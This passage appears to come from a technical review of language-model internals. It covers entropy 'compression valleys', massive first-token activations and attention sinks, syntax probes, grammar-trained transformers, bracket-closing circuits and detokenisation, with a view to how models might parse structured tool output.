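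But the entropy of one prompt's matrix measures how that prompt's tokens are spread relative to each other. Testing whether a layer has discarded information requires comparing different prompts to see whether later layers could still distinguish them. Skean and colleagues also found some evidence against filtering. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts were only mildly compressed, and the marked drop in entropy appeared after the network had added them to the residual stream. This would be expected if the stream already contained something very large.

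### One very long vector

Many tokenisers put a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, in front of every text. In the middle layers of many models, a few coordinates of this token's hidden state grow to thousands of times the usual size. Researchers call these massive activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues connected them to the valley and to attention sinks. They ran six models on about 7,500 school maths problems and recorded the entropy, the length (norm) of the BOS vector and the attention it received. At the same layers, the norm rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy fell sharply and attention moved to BOS. Within each model, this happened at the same layer whatever the prompt.

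They also proved that a long enough vector forces the entropy down. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector, $M=\lVert x_0\rVert^2$ its energy, and $R=\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ the energy of all the other tokens. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, and let

$$\alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\neq0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

measure how far the other tokens line up with the first, from 0 to 1. Theorem 1 states that

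$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R .$$

The most energy that any single direction holds is $\sigma_1^2$. The direction of $x_0$ holds all of the first token's energy, $M$, plus $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$ from each other token. The other tokens' contributions sum to $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

A corollary turns this into a bound on the entropy. With $c=M/R$, the top direction's share satisfies

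$$p_1\ge p=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},$$

and

$$H(X)\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

The right-hand side is the entropy when the top direction holds exactly the share $p$ and the rest is spread evenly over the remaining directions. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to this bound, so the single long vector accounts for nearly all of the valley there.

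### An example with 100 tokens

Take a log of 100 tokens in which the first has norm 1,000 and the other 99 have norm 10. Then $M=1{,}000{,}000$, $R=99\times100=9{,}900$ and $c\approx101$. Even in the least favourable case, $\alpha=0$, the corollary gives

$$p_1\ge\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}009{,}900}\approx0.990 .$$

At least 99% of the energy lies in one direction, even if the other 99 vectors are as different as possible (mutually orthogonal). The entropy is then about 0.10 (in natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of $\ln 100\approx4.61$. The normalised entropy is 0.02, and the effective number of directions is 1.1.

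Leaving out the first row changes the result completely. The remaining 99 vectors have equal norms and are orthogonal, so each direction holds $1/99$ of the energy and the entropy is $\ln 99\approx4.60$, the highest possible value for 99 rows. The opposite extreme, in which the other 99 tokens all have the same vector, is a useful comparison:

| The other 99 tokens | Entropy with all 100 rows | Entropy without the first row |
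|---|---|---|
| Mutually orthogonal | 0.10 | 4.60 |
| All identical | 0.06 | 0 |

Both rows assume that the other tokens are orthogonal to the first. With the first token included, the entropy is nearly the same whether the other tokens in the log each have their own direction or have all become the same.

The dominant direction also cannot contain a summary of the log, because the causal mask makes the first position's hidden state depend only on the first token. If this token is BOS, its vector is the same for every prompt. In most current models, the vector's length also doesn't overwhelm the other tokens in later computation, because these models apply layer normalisation to each token's vector before the attention and feed-forward layers use it. Low matrix entropy therefore shows where the residual stream's energy is concentrated, but gives almost no information about whether the model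 can still find `db-7` or its status code.

The recovery after the valley is another reason to doubt that anything was lost. Each layer computes its states only from those of the previous layer, so any detail of the log that the late layers hold must also have been in the middle layers, even if it accounted for a tiny share of the energy.

None of this rules out that the other tokens are compressed as well. A direct check would be to drop the first row of an unmodified model's hidden states and recompute the entropy. This would take almost no compute, but nobody seems to have published it.

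### Removing the massive activation

In Llama 3 8B, the feed-forward part of the first layer produces the massive activation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated its contribution to the BOS token and left everything else in place, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate, the share of attention heads that put a lot of weight on BOS, fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1. The BOS norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms.

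The paper gives these entropies in bits, but its related plots are labelled as normalised entropy, which makes more sense because half a bit would itself be extreme compression. On a normalised scale, 0.45 would mean about eight effective directions for a prompt of 100 tokens, so the remaining tokens would still be far from evenly spread. However, this result describes an altered network, in which attention also flows differently.

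The ablation is good evidence that massive activations cause the valley in this model. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing a single stage only partly reduced the compression. In Gemma 7B, all the token vectors start out long, and the network produces the same imbalance by shrinking the others while BOS stays long. The experiment measured geometry and attention but did not test whether the altered models could still answer questions, so it does not show what the valley is for.

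### Why heads attend to the first token

An attention head has to put its weight somewhere, even when no token is relevant. According to the most common explanation of attention sinks, the spare weight goes to the first token (BOS). This token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *SinkRouter* (2026) supports this by comparing measurements from heads that put over 70% of their weight on BOS with those from heads that put less than 30% there. The BOS-heavy heads wrote much smaller updates in most layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also cite the idea that sinks guard against repeated averaging, which Lee mentions too.

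The first position seems to matter more than the BOS token itself, since models without one also develop attention sinks at position zero (*What Makes Position Zero Special?*, 2026). *BOS Summary* (2026) changed what the first token attends to at a single layer during prefill, which made its state depend on the prompt. Later layers then attended less to the first token and more to prompt tokens. The token apparently works as a sink partly because its state is the same for every input, whereas a gist would have to vary with the prompt.

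However, sinks and massive activations don't always occur together. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an ablation that shrank the massive activations without shrinking the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also acknowledge cases in which sinks persisted after the compression had gone. Their data fit this looser connection, with layer-to-layer changes in the BOS norm correlating at −0.9 with changes in entropy but only at 0.58 with changes in the sink rate. The norm's link to entropy follows from algebra, but how closely it tracks sinks depends on what each model has learned.

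### Mix, compress, refine

From these measurements, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that a decoder works in three phases:

- Mixing (roughly the first 20% of the layers): attention is broad, and tokens gather context from each other.
- Compression (20 to 85%): massive activations appear, entropy drops and heads turn to the sink, which limits further mixing.
- Refinement (85 to 100%): the norms even out, entropy rises and many heads attend sharply to a particular position, such as the token itself or the one before it.

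The boundaries vary between models, and in some the mixing phase is only the first layer. The scheme, like the parse-first account, places broad context-gathering early. It differs from the four stages of Lad and colleagues by using the norm of one vector to mark the boundaries.

The paper's description of the middle phase, in which "a few dominant directions preserve high-level context while discarding redundancies", goes further than the evidence. The most dominant direction belongs to the first token, which has no access to the context. If the middle layers preserve high-level context, they do so in the small remaining share of the energy, which the theorem does not cover.

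The claim that mixing halts is also too strong. A head counts towards the sink rate if its average weight on BOS is at least 0.3, so even at a sink rate of 1, heads can give up to 70% of their attention to other tokens. A separate measure of how broadly heads attend fell from above 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. This drop is large but leaves the measure well above zero, and a head that attends very precisely to one relevant token would also score low. Sink strength varied with the prompt too. A middle layer could therefore still retrieve a status code from the log.

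Task results give mixed evidence that compression is useful. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied each model's output layer to its intermediate states, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed flat until about 40 to 60% of the depth, then rose sharply in the larger models. On embedding tests, performance peaked between 25 and 75% of the depth. They conclude that compression helps with classifying and retrieving texts, but that generating text also needs the refinement phase. This is plausible, but embedding performance and compression could peak in the same layers without one causing the other.

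### Measures less dominated by one token

Subtracting the average token vector, a common precaution, doesn't solve the problem. In the example above, the first token's direction still holds 99% of the energy afterwards. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, subtracted the average before measuring effective rank, the exponential of the same kind of entropy. Across 14 models and 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, effective rank reached its lowest point in the middle layers and then rose again. This confirms that the valley is widespread, but a long first-token vector could produce it here too.

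Eliasof distinguishes this "geometric bottleneck" from an information bottleneck. In one of his interventions, changing the internal representation of one answer option around the compressed region could shift which option the model later preferred. The states there must therefore still carry information specific to individual options, and later layers use it.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) computed entropy over only the 30% of token positions where the model was least certain of the next token. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, entropy was still high in the early layers, low in the middle and high again in the late layers. But a model is usually very uncertain about what follows the first token of a text, so the filter probably keeps the first token's row, which matters most for this measurement.

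*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimated from the similarity between layers how much of their depth sixteen models use, and compared the estimates with a reference value. Gemma-3-12b, whose first token had 11 times the usual norm at layer 7, was the only model in the main panel above the reference. Rescaling every token to the same length put it below, and so did using only the first token after BOS. The other models were already below the reference and, with one borderline exception, stayed there under these controls. One long vector can therefore reverse the finding for a single model without explaining the general pattern, and the same could be true of the valley.

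Intrinsic dimension avoids the problem by using distances between neighbours instead of energy. It is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally, so a curved sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two even in a space of thousands of dimensions. One common estimator takes the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ from each of $N$ points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes

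$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)} .$$

A massive first token is far from every other token, so it is never one of their nearest neighbours. The distances to its own two nearest neighbours are almost equal, so it adds nearly nothing to the sum. Including it among 100 tokens therefore changes the estimate of intrinsic dimension by about 1%, whereas in the example it changed the matrix entropy from 4.60 to 0.10. A layer can thus have a very low matrix entropy and a high intrinsic dimension at the same time.

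*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) summarises earlier studies of intrinsic dimension, including Valeriani et al. (2023) and Cheng et al. (2025), as showing that representations pass through phases of expansion, contraction and abstraction. Cheng et al. refer to a "high-dimensional abstraction phase" in their title, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstraction means compressing the input into a few directions. More recent work has not settled on intrinsic dimension as the measure. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), which also describes three phases, uses effective rank.

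### Surface wording at mid-depth

Under the normalisation account, texts with the same content should end up close together whatever their wording. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with triplets of sentences. In one triplet, the anchor sentence describes people near a table with open pizza boxes. The second sentence paraphrases it ("Individuals are positioned close to…"), and the third, a distractor, repeats the anchor but replaces "open" with "closed". A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings.

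Shared wording caused errors at every depth. Representations averaged over all tokens often did worse in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. On the harder set of triplets, errors were still frequent in the upper layers. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed. This matters for tool output, where two log lines may differ only in a status code.

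Averaging over token representations may explain part of the mid-depth dip. If the average includes a first token with a massive norm, it stays close to the same direction for every input, and the other tokens shift it only slightly. More tokens shift it further, so a paraphrase longer than the anchor moves away from the anchor even if the meaning is the same, while a distractor with one swapped word usually keeps the anchor's length. Gemma-3-12b, one of the models tested, has a first token with 11 times the usual norm. However, representations taken from the last token alone also stagnated or improved only slowly over the same layers, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

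Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token at each position. The probe did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. By the same argument as for the entropy valley, the recovery suggests that the middle layers kept the token's identity in a form that was harder for a linear probe to decode. Earlier positions have no access to the token, so apart from what the context makes predictable, its identity must have stayed in the middle layers' state at its own position. The mid-depth decline alone would have suggested that the network discards surface form, as the normalisation account predicts.

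The middle layers lost readable wording without representing meaning any better. On several kinds of embedding task, performance dipped at 40 to 60% of the depth, around the entropy minimum, and usually peaked in the last few layers. This contradicts the mid-depth peak that both Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report from the same benchmark. The studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement, but the disagreement still weakens the idea that maximum compression produces the best representation. One embedding model with bidirectional attention had a similar dip although its entropy stayed roughly constant, so the dip doesn't depend on an entropy minimum.

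These results count against a strong version of normalisation, in which the network has removed surface form by the middle layers and reasons over what is left. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which later layers read content from a small set of directions where the paraphrase and the anchor agree, because distance in the full space mixes all directions together. Activation patching restricted to those directions could test the weaker version. The triplets are all ordinary sentences, so the results may not apply to columns or JSON fields.

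### A model with a narrow middle

Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) changed the valley through the architecture in *Variable-Width Transformers*. They trained models with wide early and late layers and narrow middle layers. The narrowest layer is about three quarters of the way through the model and has 30% of the width of the standard model used for comparison. Each narrow layer reads and writes only some coordinates of the residual stream, and the others bypass it unchanged until a wider layer uses them again.

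At two billion parameters, the standard model had a deep valley in the middle layers, where normalised entropy was near zero. The variable-width model lowered its entropy in the early layers but avoided these near-zero values. It also predicted text slightly better, with a loss of 2.726 instead of 2.751 for the same number of parameters, and needed 2.5% less computation in training. A model can therefore predict text well without a deep valley, at least at this size.

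The comparison of entropies is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues measured the new model's whole residual stream, including coordinates that the narrow layers can't access. Those coordinates still hold what earlier layers wrote, which could keep the entropy high whatever the narrow layers do. The difference could also come from a smaller massive activation on the first token. In that case, the design would have changed the length of one vector more than it changed how the model processes the text.

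## Tests for syntax trees and nested structure inside the network

Supporting the parse-first account requires evidence that a prompt's hidden states contain the structure of the input and that later layers use it. Entropy and effective rank don't provide this evidence, because they measure how the hidden states are spread out rather than what they contain. Most researchers have looked for it using English sentences, whose correct structure is known from linguistics. Fewer studies use artificial grammars and program code, which are more similar to tool output.

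### The language pipeline in BERT

Older text-analysis software usually worked as a pipeline of separate programs. One labelled each word's part of speech, the next built a parse tree from the labels, and later ones identified names, worked out who did what to whom, and decided which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to locate the layers of BERT where the information for each task appears, and found that the layers came in the same order as the programs.

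This order, which closely resembles the parse-first account, holds only on average. When Tenney and colleagues followed individual sentences through the network, they found that BERT often revised a low-level decision after higher-level information had settled an ambiguity. In "The server logs errors", for instance, "logs" could be a noun until "errors" shows that it is a verb. A pipeline of separate programs can't make such revisions, because the part-of-speech program finishes before the parser starts.

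BERT also reads in both directions, so its results don't apply directly to the decoder models behind today's agents. Its hidden state for "logs" can use the later word "errors", whereas a decoder can only resolve the ambiguity at a later position. The stages of processing could therefore appear in a different order across a decoder's layers, or in no clear order.

### Trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In the question from the log example, "Which hosts returned an error?", both "hosts" and "error" depend on "returned", while "Which" depends on "hosts" and "an" on "error". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them:

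| | Which | hosts | returned | an | error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **hosts** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **returned** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **an** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **error** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced a probe that tests for the whole tree at once. It is a matrix $B$ that maps the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words into a new space, where their squared distance should match the tree distance $d(i,j)$:

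$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx d(i,j).$$

Training finds the $B$ that minimises the average gap between the two sides on sentences with known trees. For a new sentence, the probe's tree is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The hidden states hold much more than syntax, and $B$ can ignore the rest, much as later layers would under the weaker version of normalisation.

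Squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly if every link has its own perpendicular direction. For example, "returned" can be at $(0,0,0,0)$, "hosts" at $(1,0,0,0)$, "Which" at $(1,1,0,0)$, "error" at $(0,0,1,0)$ and "an" at $(0,0,1,1)$. The difference between "Which" and "an" is then $(1,1,-1,-1)$, whose squared length is 4, as in the table.

A probe's score, the share of correct links it finds, needs a baseline for comparison. In the example, linking every word to its neighbour gets three of the four links right, missing only the one between "returned" and "error". Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an older network, but not for their baselines. According to Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the probe could not recover trees from ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context. The probe was therefore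 not building the trees from the words alone.

A decoder has to build the tree from left to right, because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. "Which" therefore has the same hidden state in "Which hosts returned an error?" and "Which returned an error?", although it is two links from "returned" in the first question's tree and one link in the second's. Any difference in the distance the probe computes between the two words must come from the hidden state of "returned".

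### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can score well by learning the task from its training labels. It could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, for example, without using any information the model encodes about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed checking for this with a control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes one for parts of speech, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps throughout the corpus, so "walk" might be labelled a preposition everywhere. Since these labels have no linguistic basis, a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

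Suppose a simple probe scores 95% on real labels and 60% on random ones, while a more flexible probe scores 96% and 90%. The flexible probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 6 points compared with 35, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found this kind of difference in part-of-speech tagging, where linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

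Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot draw on anything in the representations. This objection seems only partly right to me, because each word always gets the same random label, and hidden states do carry the word's identity.

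*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The model may still never use that information.

### Trees in models that read left to right

If models relied on the trees that probes find, models with clearer trees should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, 21 of them decoders. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

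The structural probe's score explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant ($p=0.117$). Two other syntax probes did no better. Probe scores also did not predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement, which seems to depend directly on sentence structure. Two of the probes did predict how well models match words like "themselves" to their antecedents. But a control probe, trained only on similarities between word meanings, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation of this kind is weak evidence.

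A comparison across 32 models is a coarse test, particularly when their BLiMP scores are close together. So Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one from subject to verb, in individual sentences from four difficult sets. In three of the sets, for most models, either the probe or the model was right and the other wrong on 40 to 60% of sentences. If the two were unrelated and either one were right half the time, this would happen on half the sentences, so the result is close to no relationship.

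The probes themselves may cause some of the mismatch. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, studied structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and found that the probes favour links between nearby words. When adverbs separated subject and verb by three words, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link the verb to both nouns, though less so in BERT. For very deep links, the probes did no better than distances between the raw hidden states.

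Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the probes' weakness on long links. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, the models may encode syntax in a way that no linear probe can read, and the models themselves may get some structures wrong. Overall, the probes still found links far more accurately than the baselines. Their weakness on long links makes the results of Agarwal and colleagues harder to interpret, because difficult grammatical contrasts often depend on such links and a model could use a correct tree that the probe fails to find.

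In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In the annotation scheme used to train the probe, "him" or "he" is one link from the last verb in all three. But at most layers of all 13 decoders tested, the probe placed the two words closer together in the "think" question than in the "see" question, and further apart in the "expect" question. The models therefore represent differences between clauses that the probe's training trees leave out.

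Chen and Chin then replaced the hidden state of "expect" with that of a verb like "think", or the reverse, and left the text unchanged. This should move the distance between the pronoun and the last verb in one direction and the distance between "what" and the pronoun in the other. In 8 of the 13 models, both distances moved as predicted for swaps in either direction. Swapping two verbs of the same type had no consistent effect. The verb's hidden state therefore helps determine how the model represents the clause after it. But they measured the effect on other hidden states and leave open whether the model's predictions depend on it.

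*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models. It classed 81% as purely observational, and only 19% used interventions. Bidirectional models were the sole focus of 59% of the articles and causal models of 28%. BERT accounts for 30% of the results.

Of the 147 studies with probes, 85% reported finding syntactic information, though Graichen and colleagues note that journals and researchers may favour positive results. Probes succeeded about equally often on every type of syntax, but the models' behaviour was clearly better on some types than others. This is further evidence that a probe's success doesn't measure how well a model uses the information.

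Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024) found that Gemma 2B uses a shared mechanism for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. Pushing the activations for a Spanish sentence towards those for an English one flipped the verb between singular and plural. This is normalisation in a narrow sense, since sentences in both languages share an internal code for number, which the model uses to choose the verb's form. The code covers only one grammatical feature, far less than a complete parse.

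### Models trained on nested grammars

JSON has stricter structure than English, and a context-free grammar can describe it. Such a grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with other symbols or with actual text. A much simplified grammar for JSON records might be:

```
record → { fields }
fields → field | field , fields
field  → name : value
value  → text | number | record
```

The last rule lets a record contain another record, so nesting can continue to any depth. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains that the rules produce a tree in which only the leaves are visible as text. If each rule also has a probability, as in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), researchers can generate as much training text as they want and know the correct tree for all of it.

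Allen-Zhu and Li tested for nested structure in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They used grammars that produce sentences of hundreds of tokens, whose structure can't be identified from a few neighbouring tokens. GPT-style models learned to generate these sentences accurately. The models' hidden states captured the grammar's structure, and their attention patterns resembled dynamic programming, the standard method for parsing such languages.

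Dynamic programming solves small pieces first and stores the results for reuse. Let $T(A,i,j)$ be true if the tokens from $i$ to $j$ can form a unit of type $A$. For rules that replace one symbol with two,

$$T(A,i,j)=\bigvee_{A\to BC}\ \bigvee_{k=i}^{j-1}\bigl[T(B,i,k)\wedge T(C,k+1,j)\bigr],$$

which means that some rule and some dividing point $k$ must split the stretch into two valid smaller units. This suits a decoder. Position $j$ can hold what the model knows about units ending there, and attention can fetch the unit that ended at $k$, which is always further left.

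These experiments show that next-token prediction alone can teach a transformer something like parsing. But the models were trained only on artificial grammars, so the results don't establish that a general-purpose model handles a JSON response this way. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models needed errors in their training data to handle text with a corrupted beginning, which is relevant to untidy tool output.

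BERT-type models learned very deep nesting less well than GPT-type ones, even though they have access to the whole sentence. But Graichen and colleagues found that bidirectional models tended to do better on BLiMP. Results about structure in either kind of model are therefore a poor guide to the other.

### Closing brackets

Closing brackets in code is a small parsing task that ordinary models perform routinely. After `print(str(1`, a model has to write two closing brackets, which CodeLlama-7b's tokeniser treats as a single token. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) traced how this model arrives at the right token by applying its output layer to its intermediate states, which showed the token it would have predicted at each depth.

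When the task needed two brackets, the correct token typically became the top prediction at layer 25 of 32. When it needed three or four, this happened only in the final layers. Two late attention heads, in layers 27 and 30, attended mainly to the innermost open function call. The head in layer 30 promoted the correct number of brackets, but the one in layer 27 always promoted two, so it was wrong when the answer was three or four even though it attended to the relevant structure.

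Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, extended this work to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured how much each attention head and feed-forward neuron contributed directly to the choice between one, two, three and four brackets. Most of the useful components were accurate for only one of these numbers, and many promoted wrong answers along with the right one. In CodeLlama-7b, one head in layer 30 was almost always right, making it more accurate than the whole model, which averaged 96%.

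Rai and colleagues then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. GPT-2 XL had never closed three or four brackets correctly, but strengthening ten heads this way raised its accuracy on both to nearly 100%. They strengthened the same heads in every case, and accuracy on one and two brackets stayed almost perfect, so the change can't just have been a bias towards longer answers. The model already contained the information needed for the right answer, but other components had outweighed it.

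The mechanisms are also partly redundant. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads was enough to reach nearly 100%. Such redundancy can make ablation understate a component's importance. Rai and colleagues used simple, artificial prompts and examined only components that feed the output directly, so their results provide little evidence about how earlier layers track the brackets.

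### Unfamiliar grammars

Models have seen Python's brackets in training, but a tool may return a format they have never seen. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) gave models a new grammar in the prompt, for a language that controls a robot on a grid. In most tests, they replaced keywords such as "loop" with meaningless strings. They examined only the models' answers, so the results can indicate what a parsing mechanism can achieve but not how it works.

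The task closest to reading tool output was judging whether a program obeyed the grammar. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 92% with nesting up to ten levels deep, and guessing would score about 50%. Translating instructions into code was harder. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best: 68.5% of its programs obeyed the grammar, and 39.5% had exactly the intended structure. For Mimo-V2-flash, the share of programs with the intended structure fell from 39% at a maximum depth of two to 0.5% at twenty.

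An exact match is a strict standard. Only 6% of GPT-5-mini's programs had the intended structure, but 60.5% left the robot in the right final state, so many of the programs that didn't match still worked. Li and colleagues also argue that models depend on familiar keywords, but in their direct comparison, restoring normal keywords raised Mimo-V2-flash's structural accuracy only from 9% to 10.5%, which would be three more programs in a sample of 200. The effect of depth is much better supported, and it is hard to reconcile with a general parser that works equally well on any grammar.

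### Whether parsing finishes before reasoning starts

In most of the models for which Agarwal and colleagues plotted results by layer, the structural probe performed best in the first half of the network. The studies reviewed by Graichen and colleagues most often point to the middle. These results show where a probe can read the tree most easily, but they don't establish that a parsing stage ends there. The reviewed studies generally describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers but also present in others, and Graichen and colleagues favour a gradual, overlapping change over a strict pipeline.

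The intervention by Chen and Chin is consistent with gradual parsing but doesn't establish it. Replacing the verb's hidden state had the largest effect at layer 1, and the effect shrank as the replacement moved closer to the layer where they measured the result. This may be because later words collect information from the verb over many layers. But a late replacement also has fewer layers in which to spread, so its effect would probably shrink even if parsing ended abruptly.

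The bracket studies are evidence against the idea that the model finishes working out nested structure in its early layers, at least for this task. CodeLlama-7b determined the number of brackets in the last quarter of its layers, where attention heads were still identifying which call was open. Those heads must have used information prepared by earlier layers, so the processing does happen in stages. But the last steps of working out the structure were also steps in choosing the answer.

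In a decoder, the causal mask prevents the hidden state at an opening bracket from recording whether the bracket is ever closed, so the model has to work this out at a later position. One possible method uses nesting depth, which depends only on earlier text. If the current depth is three, the innermost open bracket is the most recent one that opened at depth three, and an attention head could search for it by that depth. Likewise, a decoder can finish parsing a JSON record only at the record's end or later, and some of the parsing may happen at the question's tokens.

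### From sentences to records

None of these experiments examined a model's internals while it read JSON, a table or a log. Diego-Simón and colleagues removed sentences containing web or email addresses from their data as noise. The closest substitute is bracket matching, which tests whether a model can track nesting but not whether it can tell which values belong to the same record.

The structural probe could test this, and Stanford NLP suggests using the same method to look for other kinds of structure. In a tree of records, values from the same record are closer together than values from different records. An experimenter could train the probe only on JSON, then apply it to the same records written as columns. If the model normalises its input, the probe should still group each host with its status code. It would need to beat a baseline that links nearby tokens, since values from the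 same record are usually close together in the text. Swapping the two hosts only in the directions that the probe identifies would then show whether the model uses this structure.

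## How early layers assemble words from tokens

Before a model can link a status code to a host, it needs some representation of the host's name, which the tokeniser may have split into pieces. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "detokenisation" for assembling such pieces, to explain what the early layers of one of their own models were doing. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", although the tokeniser had split the word in two. Such neurons show that the network had combined the pieces by that layer, but not how it did so or whether later layers depended on the result.

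### Stages inferred from deleted layers

Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic because the model then spread its predictions thinly over many tokens. The 72 to 95% range for retained accuracy therefore can't include deletions of that layer. Swapping two layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one.

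Together with other measurements, this pattern suggested four stages:

1. Detokenisation joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in the early layers.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about each token in its context. Probes get better at reading properties such as place and time, but the hidden states still give little indication of the next token.
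3. Prediction ensembling starts about halfway through the network. Many neurons each raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, and the intermediate predictions move towards the final one.
4. Residual sharpening, in roughly the last tenth of the layers, mainly suppresses tokens that the model has ruled out.

The damage from deleting the first layer is weaker evidence for detokenisation than it looks. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel, so the first layer's feed-forward part processes each token separately and can't join tokens together. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding and say tokens are joined just after it. Local attention in the early layers supports their account better, but a model would also need local attention to recognise phrases or resolve grammar.

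Deleting a layer is also an imprecise way to measure what it does. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) reports that in most of the open-source models it examined, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. Deleting one layer can therefore change what its neighbour does, and the resulting damage can reflect both changes.

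Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can occur at once, and that different kinds of token may go through them differently. The first version of their paper proposed four "universal" stages, but the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, drops that word and renames the last stage "residual calibration".

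### Feeding a model the same word in two forms

Testing detokenisation directly requires knowing what the assembled word should look like inside the model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gets this reference from the thousands of common English words that have their own token. An experimenter can bypass the tokeniser and supply one of these words in pieces, such as "table" as `ta` and `ble`. The hidden state for the single token is then the target for the split version.

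Most of their experiments use Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and a pool of 8,933 words. They call their measure of success canonicity:

$$c=\cos\!\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\,h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}\right).$$

Here $h^{(30)}_{\text{split}}$ is the hidden state at the last fragment and $h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}$ is the hidden state at the single token, both after the second-to-last layer (Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero). A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, so high canonicity is a small, measurable form of normalisation.

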